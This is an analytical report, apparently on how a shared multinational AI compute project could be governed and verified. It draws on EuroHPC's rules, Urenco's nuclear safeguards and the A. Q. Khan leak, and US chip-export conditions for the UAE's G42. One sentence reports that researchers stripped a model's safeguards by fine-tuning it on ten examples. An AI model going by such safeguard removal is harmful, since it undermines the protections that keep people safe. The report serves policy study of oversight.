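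The EU always holds half of the votes in EuroHPC, and the countries divide the other half differently depending on the question. For general administration, including the rules on who may use the EU's hours, each country has an equal share, and a decision needs the EU's votes plus at least half of the countries' votes. Choosing a site needs the EU's votes plus 55% of the participating EU countries, representing 65% of their combined population. For buying or disposing of a particular machine, each country's votes are proportional to what it has committed to that machine, and a decision needs 75% of all votes.

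If three countries paid 60%, 25% and 15% of the national share of a machine, they would have 30, 12.5 and 7.5 votes on its purchase, and the EU would have 50. The EU and the largest payer could approve the purchase with their combined 80 votes, but the 70 votes of the EU and the two smaller payers would not be enough, so the largest payer has a veto. The EU also has a veto, but unlike the United States in Intelsat's early committee, it cannot decide ordinary questions alone.

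Countries can also contribute in kind, for example by covering a machine's running costs, which gives them an incentive to overvalue what they contribute. Under the regulation, contributions in kind count toward these votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. A member that defaults on its payments loses its votes until it pays, and the board can revoke its membership.

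The EU's share of computing time on a top-end EuroHPC machine is also proportional to its share of the total cost, up to 50%. The cap is 35% for mid-range machines and those built for industry. The host country, or the group of countries that paid for the machine, gets the remaining hours and divides them by agreement. After 1973, Intelsat did the reverse and based each member's required investment on its use.

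### Who may use the machines

Applicants for the EU's computing hours normally have to live or be based in an EU country, or in one associated with the relevant EU research or digital programmes. The board can admit others when it considers this to be in the EU's interest. Access is free for public bodies, for companies' EU-funded research and for small firms' own innovation. Expert reviewers usually choose among the applications. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* (2026), a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, advertised a webinar on how the evaluation and technical assessment work.

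Purely commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's hours on each machine. If the EU holds half of a machine's hours, the cap is 10% of the total. The cap does not apply to the countries' hours.

The 2021 regulation also required the machines to "focus on civilian applications", with an exception for cases that the EU considered essential for its security and defence. Within five years, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) dropped this restriction, which was rather like Intelsat's rule on non-military services. The 2021 text had provided no technical test for compliance, so whoever approved a project had to judge its purpose from the application.

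### Logs and audits

The contract with each host must specify how the host counts users' time. It also requires the host to set up a certified audit procedure for running costs and users' hours, and to send EuroHPC's board an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year. EuroHPC's director monitors whether the hours go to the right users and reports how much time each country used.

The host therefore keeps the logs and arranges for their audit. Certification should make it harder for the host to misstate the hours, since an auditor can compare the job records with the bills and the list of approved projects. An auditor should easily find that a university approved for a million core-hours used two million, but the totals would not show whether it used its approved hours for the work it had proposed.

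EU auditors have stronger powers in financial matters. The 2021 regulation gives Commission staff and the EU's Court of Auditors access to EuroHPC's premises and to the electronic information they need. The EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor can make on-the-spot inspections when investigating fraud or other illegal activity that affects the EU's finances. An investigator who suspected that a host was selling EuroHPC's hours privately could presumably examine the job logs. None of these provisions requires routine checks that a program does what its owner described.

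Confidentiality is a reason to limit what auditors can see. The host must protect trade secrets, personal data and private communications, and machines for industrial users have stricter security requirements. A rule that let auditors read every program would deter some of the companies that EuroHPC wants to attract.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In 2024 the EU extended EuroHPC to AI. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) created "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with support staff and training. The EU pays up to half the cost of such a computer and gets a matching share of its time. Start-ups and small firms receive dedicated access. The rules took effect in July 2024, according to EuroHPC JU (2024).

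Only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with the EU's values are eligible. This condition is closer than anything in the physics grid to a rule about what a model does, but it applies to the proposal, not the trained model. A start-up could propose a medical chatbot, win the hours and train a model to write phishing emails instead, and its account name, chip type and hours would all still match its allocation.

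The 2026 amendment added much larger "AI gigafactories" for training and running very large models. It came into force on 20 January, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). According to the amendment's preamble, frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have. Private consortia will build and run the gigafactories. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or promises to buy computing hours of the same value, and the participating countries must together contribute at least as much.

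If the EU pays 17% and the participating countries together pay another 17%, the public side gets 34% of the hours and the consortium keeps 66%. The yearly audit report covers only the EU's hours, about a sixth of the total in this case. Each participating country negotiates reporting and audit terms for its own hours in a separate agreement. The Council of the European Union requires the contract to give the EU "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the gigafactory for security reasons, which might well extend to the consortium's hours. But the regulation sets no ongoing duty to report how those hours are used. For an ordinary EuroHPC machine, by contrast, the host's audit procedure must cover users' time in general.

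Most of the safeguards apply before anyone runs a job. Companies from outside the participating countries face restrictions or exclusion from a consortium when the EU sees a risk to its security or strategic interests. Countries that sign a cooperation agreement with the EU are in principle exempt. Users from outside the EU must meet the same conditions as consortium members. A public body made up of the Commission and the countries that paid must approve in advance any sensitive access deal with a foreign organisation, change of control, move of critical equipment out of the EU or significant change in the gigafactory's purpose.

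Officials have a fair chance of noticing a change of ownership, because it leaves documents, or the relocation of a cluster, because it leaves an empty hall. They would find it much harder to notice a customer from an approved country giving its login to someone in an excluded one, or a customer downloading the finished weights and sending them abroad.

The EU may give free computing hours to European teams that build open frontier models, on condition that they make the models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. If a team publishes its model's weights, nobody needs to check who holds copies.

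The amendment also allows a gigafactory to span several countries, with fast links between the sites and a single consortium in charge. This is the closest EuroHPC's rules come to the joint training run in the three-country example. Each country has its own host, which answers separately to the EU for the EU money it receives. The consortium's contract has to divide the technical and operational responsibilities, so someone would be responsible for explaining why a site was slow. Because one consortium runs all the sites, the engineers might also be able to see each other's logs, which three governments that distrust one another would probably not allow.

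EU politicians have called this programme a "CERN for AI". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the comparison in Paris in February 2025, when she announced the gigafactories. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reported soon afterwards that CERN's own host country might not be able to take part, and a Commission spokeswoman told the outlet that the reference to CERN was symbolic. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts behind the phrase. The gigafactory scheme resembles Intelsat more than CERN, because a country's computing hours and its votes on each gigafactory's public oversight body depend on how much money it contributes, whereas CERN gives every state an equal vote.

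### Why members have had little reason to cheat

Neither system has had a member with much to gain from cheating. Computing for particle physics is cheap by the standards of AI. IN2P3 relays an estimate for CMS, one of the four big experiments at CERN's collider, that the processors needed for the start of the next run would fill 170 racks if housed in one data centre, draw 5 megawatts and cost about 100 million Swiss francs. In the three-country example, each country's 100,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts if they were H100s, before counting cooling or other equipment.

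The physicists at each site also want the results, and they wait longer for their data if their site fails to run its simulations. Contributors get public credit. NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier 1 facility Annual report 2025* counts 437 ALICE and ATLAS papers from that year, all of which acknowledge the Nordic centres. A country that can't afford its pledge can lower it openly, as Bern did, and faces no penalty that would be worth lying to avoid. The American share of ALICE's computing is set to fall from 8.2% to 7.2% in 2027 as the country's participation in the experiment shrinks.

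EuroHPC removes a motive for cheating in a different way. The countries that pay for its ordinary machines keep at least half of the hours, so a government that wants to train a national language model can use its own allocation and has no need to disguise the job. A shared AI project could copy this by leaving each member a declared share of its chips for private work. In the three-country example, the suspected government could then have trained its model openly on 10,000 chips and declared 90,000 for the joint run. The project would lose some speed. The arrangement would also not help if the members had agreed to limit the size of private models, because the inspector would still have to find out what those 10,000 chips were doing.

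## Urenco and nuclear safeguards: inspecting a plant without learning its designs

The countries behind Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, had serious reasons to worry about cheating. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share, and a gas centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel at around 4% could also be misused to make material for bombs. When Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to pool their centrifuge programmes in 1970, they had to control both the uranium and the centrifuge designs. A shared AI project would have similar problems controlling its chips and its model weights.

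### Three governments with a veto each

The three governments signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo, and it took effect in July 1971. The text, which appears in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country an equal stake in the joint business. A Joint Committee of one representative from each government supervises the work and takes every decision unanimously. Any one government can therefore block a proposal, unlike in Intelsat, where the smaller members had to combine to stop the United States.

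The committee must approve any transfer of the technology outside the three countries, any licence to use it there and any export of equipment or enriched uranium. It also approves the sites of major plants and changes in the ownership of the joint companies, which must obey its instructions. In 2013 the British government and two German utilities wanted to sell their shares. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments guard it rather than the shareholders. The Dutch government was more worried, and asked for the power to dismiss directors and veto later share sales.

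Members may not use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government planning new commercial research must first offer the programme to the joint company, which has four months to accept it. If the company declines, the government can go ahead but must offer the company the results before using them. A shared AI project could adopt the same rule for members' private models, but the treaty has no method for discovering a programme that a government never offered.

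The treaty also provides for much more thorough checks on uranium than on secrets. Outside inspectors verify what happens to the uranium, while each country appoints its own agency to protect the secret information on its territory. The Joint Committee can demand reports from these agencies, but the treaty gives it no right to send anyone to inspect. If a secret leaks, or someone reasonably suspects a leak, the country concerned must report it without delay. Only that country investigates and prosecutes, although the others can submit evidence and it must tell them the outcome.

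### A plant without its designs

Urenco has a plant in each of the three founding countries and, since 2010, one in New Mexico. The United States hosts a working centrifuge plant without having received the knowledge to build another. A 1992 agreement made the New Mexico plant possible, and the five governments' *Treaty of Paris* (2011), which covers further plants of this kind, kept that agreement in force.

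A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), holds the designs and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French company Areva each took a half share in it. Hibbs and Rengifo describe the plants as black boxes, because even their operators, Urenco and Areva, do not have access to the technology inside. However, some staff at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary received classified design information, because a regulator has to confirm that a plant is safe.

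Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France supervise the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) through a committee that decides unanimously. The committee operates under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Owning shares does not give anyone access to classified information. People who see the more sensitive material need a security clearance and a reason to know, and must be citizens of one of the four countries unless the committee agrees otherwise. Each country registers documents classified as secret or above and counts them every year. This is somewhat like accounting for uranium, but the count cannot detect unregistered copies.

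In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, adopted a similar approach for enrichment plants in general. According to its guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), suppliers of established technologies should deliver plants under conditions that prevent the buyer from replicating them. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20%, and design the plant to make such enrichment as difficult as practicable.

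The host can still misuse the plant it has. A black box limits an operator's ability to misuse the technology but does not eliminate it, according to *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* (Friend, 2010), a summary of a meeting of 77 operators, inspectors, officials and researchers. API access puts members of an AI project in a similar position.

### Declaring and counting the uranium

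Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the most common kind of agreement, a country places all its nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains how they work at a plant like Urenco's.

A country must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Inspectors visit during construction and later walk through the finished plant with detailed plans, looking for anything the plans leave out. They keep checking for changes until the plant has closed and its essential equipment has been removed or disabled.

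Once uranium arrives, the operator divides the plant into accounting areas and records what enters and leaves each one. At least once a year it measures everything in stock and works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because scales and samples are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of the equipment. If a large plant handles 40 tonnes of uranium-235 a year with an overall measurement error of 0.2%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. Bigger plants have more uncertainty unless their measurements improve, so accounting alone is less reassuring for them.

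Inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, then weigh and measure a random selection of the cylinders that hold the uranium. Some quick methods will reveal an empty cylinder, but finding a small shortfall takes much more accurate measurements. After checking a cylinder, inspectors can seal it or leave a camera trained on it so they don't have to measure it again at the next visit. If a seal is broken, they know to re-measure that cylinder, though the break alone doesn't prove that anyone took anything.

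The IAEA aims to have all of an enrichment plant's receipts and shipments available for checking, and to check at least 20% of the flow at random. At some plants, the operator files declarations in a "mailbox", and inspectors compare them with what they find on short-notice visits. If the operator cannot change an entry afterwards, it has to file accurately without knowing what the inspectors will check. Hashes would serve the same purpose in a data centre.

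### How much uranium, and how quickly

The IAEA bases its inspection effort on two goals. The quantity goal is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should notice. IAEA (2022), the latest edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, sets out the terms. The main figures are:

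| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The time limits come from estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the pessimistic assumptions behind these estimates: the country already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested them, and has finished the rest of the weapon. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country.

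The quantity goal determines how many checks inspectors need to make. Suppose the goal is to detect the theft of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 from a store of 200 cylinders, each containing 60 kilograms of it in low-enriched uranium. A thief would have to empty two cylinders, and inspectors would need to check 137 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the goal were 150 kilograms, the thief would have to empty three, and 107 checks would be enough. If the thief instead collected 75 kilograms by taking 3 kilograms from each of 25 cylinders, only 17 checks would be needed, but each would have to be accurate enough to detect that 5% was missing.

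The timeliness goal determines how often inspectors come. A yearly inventory would be enough for a plant that could only hold low-enriched uranium. But an enrichment plant might secretly produce highly enriched uranium, for which the goal is to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms within one month. This is a reason for more frequent visits, and the IAEA usually makes interim inspections monthly, unannounced ones several times a year, or both. It carried out 2,262 inspections worldwide in the year to June 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

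### Unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls

To check for secret production of highly enriched uranium, inspectors have to look inside the centrifuge halls. The plants' owners had good reasons to keep them out, since a knowledgeable visitor might learn how to build the centrifuges. Walker (2017) used government documents in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* to trace the dispute, which delayed agreement on a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

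In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that the project decided to let IAEA inspectors into the centrifuge halls without warning, but only a limited number of times, and to have them do most of their work elsewhere in the plant. It reached this decision in February 1983. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the method was supposed to apply equally to all holders of the technology. That mattered commercially, because an operator that admitted inspectors while its competitors refused would have taken all the risk of leaking its designs.

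The compromise depends on inspectors needing to see fairly little. They look for changes in the pipework, unexplained pipes leaving the hall and any place where someone could add or remove undeclared uranium. They can take measurements, and since 1996 they have also wiped surfaces to collect tiny particles that might reveal enrichment above the declared level. They don't need to know how a centrifuge works. The IAEA recommends fixed routes that let inspectors see the pipes but not the sensitive technology, and operators may use curtains or covers where a fixed route is not enough. Design documents that inspectors sometimes need can stay at the plant, in a store that both the IAEA and the country have sealed.

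At the conference Friend describes, 26 years later, participants still disagreed over whether monitoring instruments should send data to the IAEA's headquarters. Staff of the enrichment companies and Euratom had security clearances, but IAEA staff did not, and some delegates asked how anyone could trust IAEA staff with secrets. Participants did agree that having inspectors on site was invaluable, because a person may notice something odd that an instrument would miss. In 2024, according to ANS's *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center*, Urenco began turning a retired plant in England into a place where the IAEA could train inspectors and test equipment. A shared AI project could similarly use an old data centre to let inspectors practise without exposing anyone's current work.

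Urenco's unanimity rule also made these negotiations harder. Walker found that the three governments struggled to agree on a position during the project's first year. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the Almelo plant. He concluded that the partnership may have delayed inspection there but was probably still worth having, because joint control itself made proliferation less likely. An AI project that gave each member a veto over inspection rules should expect similar delays, and would do better to settle the rules before anyone installs the chips.

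### What A. Q. Khan took

This accounting would not have caught the most damaging leak in Urenco's history. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping translate German documents on a newer centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not return to his job. Hibbs and Rengifo write that secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran used the technology he stole.

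Khan took knowledge rather than uranium, so the uranium accounts could have balanced to the gram and every seal could have been intact on the day he left.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, told his superiors that he suspected Khan of spying. By the autumn of 1975 the Dutch security service was watching Khan, and his employer had moved him away from centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. This is one man's recollection after thirty years. If it is right, Khan stayed free partly because people who knew enough to stop him chose not to, and better monitoring would not have changed that decision.

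According to the American campaign group Public Citizen, a Dutch court later sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but the verdict was overturned on a legal technicality. The group's account also suggests that his was not the only leak. Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert who had worked for one of Urenco's German suppliers, told a trade magazine in 1990 that he had seen blueprints resembling an early Urenco design in Iraq two years earlier. Both men had worked for outside firms, so a project would be wise to include such firms in its security rules.

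The governments did tighten their controls. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, they have had a common system for protecting the information since at least the mid-1990s, with support from police and counterintelligence agencies. The Treaty of Cardiff requires a country that suspects a leak to promptly tell the committee and every other member's security agency. The country must also investigate and report what it has done to prevent a repeat. But the country where the leak happened still decides whether to prosecute, and the treaty still doesn't provide for outside inspection of how well members keep secrets.

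### Which parts carry over to AI

Inspectors could count chips much as they count cylinders. They could check serial numbers against a declaration, inspect randomly chosen racks and seal any spare chips. If a country in the three-country example had quietly sold 10,000 chips, a physical inventory would probably reveal it.

The suspected country may still have all its chips but have used some of them for unauthorized work. A yearly count can reveal that uranium was removed in March because it is still missing in December. But a chip that trained a private model in March can be back on the joint run when inspectors arrive, looking exactly as it did before. Inspectors therefore need records from when the work was done.

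Surprise visits would also be less useful at a data centre. Reconfiguring a centrifuge plant means changing pipes, and the operator can't put them all back while an inspector waits at the gate, whereas a data centre operator can stop a training job in seconds. A visit could still find undeclared cables or extra machines, but a private job may not need either.

A timeliness goal is still a good idea for compute, and it is easy to calculate. Suppose the members forbid private training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 diverted chips would take 289 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 would take 29 days. Members with more chips would therefore need more frequent checks. A timeliness goal wouldn't be useful for model weights, because copying a one-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes.

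Weights are more like Khan's documents than like uranium, but they are easier to use once stolen. Pakistan needed years, specialised parts and foreign suppliers to turn designs into a working plant, so other governments had time to notice and could restrict some exports. Someone who steals a model needs only suitable chips to run it. Chip controls therefore offer some protection against the use of stolen weights, but much less if the thief already has a data centre.

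Two limits of nuclear safeguards would probably also reappear in an AI project. Friend reports an argument that there is little point in making inspections of a declared plant ever more thorough, because at some stage a country will build a secret one. The IAEA has responded to such problems by looking at whole countries as well as individual plants, a "State-level" approach that Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date to 2004. The other limit is unequal treatment. About three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was outside international safeguards at the time of Friend's conference, because most plants in nuclear-weapon states were exempt or the IAEA had chosen not to inspect them. Some operators whose plants were inspected thought this unfair. Smaller members of an AI project would have the same complaint if the country with the most chips exempted its own.

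### The objection that most computing is harmless

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that enriched uranium has few uses, while compute has many. Hospitals, banks, film studios and universities use powerful chips. An agency that had to approve or inspect all these uses would be expensive and intrusive, and could easily become a tool for surveillance or for protecting the largest companies.

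Baker and colleagues address this by overseeing only very large jobs, which would leave nearly all users alone but miss smaller dangers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, which no compute threshold could catch. The limit still seems about right for a shared project where the main worry is a member secretly training a large model.

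Another reply is that most enriched uranium is harmless too. Nearly all of what Urenco makes becomes fuel for power stations, and safeguards let countries have that fuel without others assuming they want weapons. The many good uses of compute are a reason not to ban it, and they may also strengthen the case for verification. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless users as well as military ones. If exporters could check how buyers used the chips, they might be able to sell to many more buyers.

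The objection is more convincing about what inspectors would have to examine. They can measure uranium's enrichment level, which separates ordinary fuel from material much closer to a bomb, without learning anything about the centrifuges. Compute has no such property, since 10^26 FLOP spent on weather forecasting and 10^26 FLOP spent on a forbidden model can use the same chips for the same number of hours. A limit on total FLOP may also become outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose developer claimed performance close to the leading models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes still favours an international body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, with many of the checks built into the chips. Such a body would need some evidence about the content of the work, whereas the Hexapartite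 agreement succeeded largely because its inspectors could do their job without understanding the centrifuges.

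## The United States and the United Arab Emirates: conditions on exported AI chips

The United States already supplies advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the basis of promises about who will use them and where they will stay. The main local buyer is G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. These promises are similar to those that members of a shared AI project would make, although here one government controls the supply and the other side buys. American officials have had to decide what evidence of compliance they would accept.

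### From a company deal to licence-free chips

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft received a minority stake, and its vice chair, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Ties to China had limited the UAE's access to American chips, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites press reports that G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and scale back its presence in China.

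The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to Microsoft (2024), the agreement is between the two companies, despite its name, and they developed it in close consultation with both governments. A later Microsoft post lists the areas the agreement covers: cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and "Know Your Customer" checks, which establish who a customer is before the company serves them. Both companies must meet or exceed American standards in these areas. Microsoft adds that it consulted Democrats and Republicans in Congress and changed the draft in response.

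The two governments announced their own partnership in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it and operate it with American companies. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the official announcement gave no number. The quantities that Microsoft and the US government have confirmed are smaller:

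| Date | Recipient | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, supplied as GB300s |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| 10 July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight US companies | No licence needed and no stated limit |

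Nvidia's GB300 is much newer than its A100, released in 2020, and has about eight times the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. G42's approval was therefore equivalent to roughly 280,000 A100s, more than three times the total for Microsoft's two sets of licences. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

The November figure comes from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which also approved the same amount for the Saudi company Humain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, made the July change in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approved government agencies include the armed forces. The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other organisations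 in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips.

The number of chips delivered is harder to establish. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, but The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) gives no count. Accounts of the campus's capacity also differ. The ambassador expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026), while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts during 2026. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year and the rest as only planned.

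After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. This makes sense during a war, but it gives inspectors more buildings to visit, and the UAE has a good reason to keep their locations secret. In the July rule's column for recipients' addresses, the entries for G42 and Core42 both read "reserved".

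### Promises, checks and penalties

The public documents describe in general terms what the UAE and its companies promised, but give much less information about how anyone would establish a breach.

| Promise | Who checks | Evidence | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved organisations receive the chips | BIS, which has an export control officer in the UAE | Export filings and shipping records | Penalties under export law, or loss of approval |
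| Operators check their customers | The operators, with some government oversight | Customer records and usage logs | Unpublished |
| Data centres meet physical and cyber security standards | The companies and their auditors; BIS monitors G42 | Audits and reports to BIS, contents unpublished | Unpublished, though BIS could refuse future chips |
| Chips stay where they are supposed to be | BIS and UAE authorities | Inspections, and the location checks that G42 describes | Penalties under export law, or loss of approval |
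| The UAE matches its data centres with investment in American ones | A joint working group | Finance and construction in the United States | None stated |

The most important details are unpublished. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but did not list the requirements. The text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement, including any penalties, is also unpublished. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "a set of joint commitments", and the Commerce Department's version gives the governments 30 days to form a working group that would monitor progress. US law generally keeps export licence details confidential, which protects trade secrets but also prevents outsiders from judging whether G42 has complied with its licence.

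The July 2026 rule weakened one of the checks by letting G42 buy advanced chips without a licence. A licence can carry conditions for a particular sale, and an application lets officials ask what happened to the previous chips. BIS expects the rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year. The rule attaches no security or reporting conditions of its own to the chips G42 can now buy without a licence. BIS's general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the earlier conditions presumably still cover chips shipped under the November approval. But an outsider can't tell whether G42 has to meet the same conditions for its newer chips.

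Rules about recipients also don't determine who uses the chips. The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The July rule requires the recipient and all end users of a chip to be approved, but it does not mention customers who rent remote access to it. An approved provider could have thousands of such customers, so the May commitment depends mostly on the provider's own checks.

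American operators make those checks somewhat more credible. Microsoft had nearly 100 engineers in the UAE in late 2025, and it could lose a large business in the United States if it breaks American law. Its staff can see who rents its machines without permission from G42. However, the November approval let G42 buy chips itself, and the July rule added the UAE's government agencies. The US government would need either people on site or data it can trust to check chips in data centres run by G42 or those agencies.

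Model weights receive even less attention. Neither the July rule nor the Commerce Department's announcements of the campus and the G42 approval mention them, although the Microsoft–G42 agreement covers technology transfer in general. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of those models' weights are presumably stored there. The companies have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights, but counting chips would not show whether someone had copied them.

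The investment promise is easier to check, because the United States can look at data centres on its own soil. The White House described a commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The two countries could still disagree about how much of a partly financed data centre counts. If an Emirati fund lent a tenth of the money for a 1-gigawatt data centre in Texas, the UAE might count the full gigawatt towards its commitment, while the United States might count only 100 megawatts.

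### How G42 describes its controls

G42 keeps regulated American chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* lists its safeguards as access controls for buildings and computers, staff screening, continuous monitoring, logging and the separation of regulated systems from others. These safeguards follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*.

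G42 is also developing a system that would let American officials see how its chips are used. The company describes it as a way to verify the location and physical control of the hardware and to provide continuous information about authorised use. The UAE Embassy calls the system the Common Operating Picture and describes it as a pilot. According to the embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload and token, and checks in real time that only authorised organisations have access.

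If this worked as described, inspectors could learn some things that a visit alone cannot show, such as which account had used a rack several days earlier. But G42 would still run the machines that produce the records, so officials would need some assurance that the software kept accurate records and covered every chip.

Most of the evidence that these controls work comes from the parties themselves. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release, describes the Regulated Technology Environment as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. UAE Perspectives (2025) mentions regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments, but gives no results. Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg in an interview that the company already had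 safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access.

The best outside support comes from Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who told a House committee that the system provided an "unprecedented level of transparency" and was a welcome step. (The embassy dates the hearing to February 2025, before the partnership existed, so it was probably in February 2026.) His approval carries some weight because the system is supposed to reassure his government. However, he also promotes the partnership, and elsewhere he said the system "could allow" American officials to have full transparency, which is a claim about its potential that isn't backed by test results.

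Helberg called the framework voluntary. If it is legally voluntary, G42 could presumably stop sharing the data without breaching a licence, although it would be unwise to do so shortly before asking for more chips.

### Would refusing to sell have been safer?

Supporters argue that the United States gains more influence by selling chips under conditions than by refusing to sell them. A country that can't buy American chips may turn to Chinese ones, and then Washington has no say over who uses them. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that the Biden administration valued the G42 deal because it displaced Huawei. The Trump administration has made a similar case for spreading American technology among partners.

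The removal of Huawei's equipment, if the press reports are right, is a success for this approach. But G42 agreed to it when it still had few American chips and badly wanted more. Critics of such deals worry about what happens once the chips are installed. The National (2025) reported criticism of the UAE deal alongside a reply that fears of hardware smuggling were "blown wildly out of proportion". Even if those fears are overblown, a forbidden customer can use the chips by logging in from abroad, while every chip stays in its declared rack.

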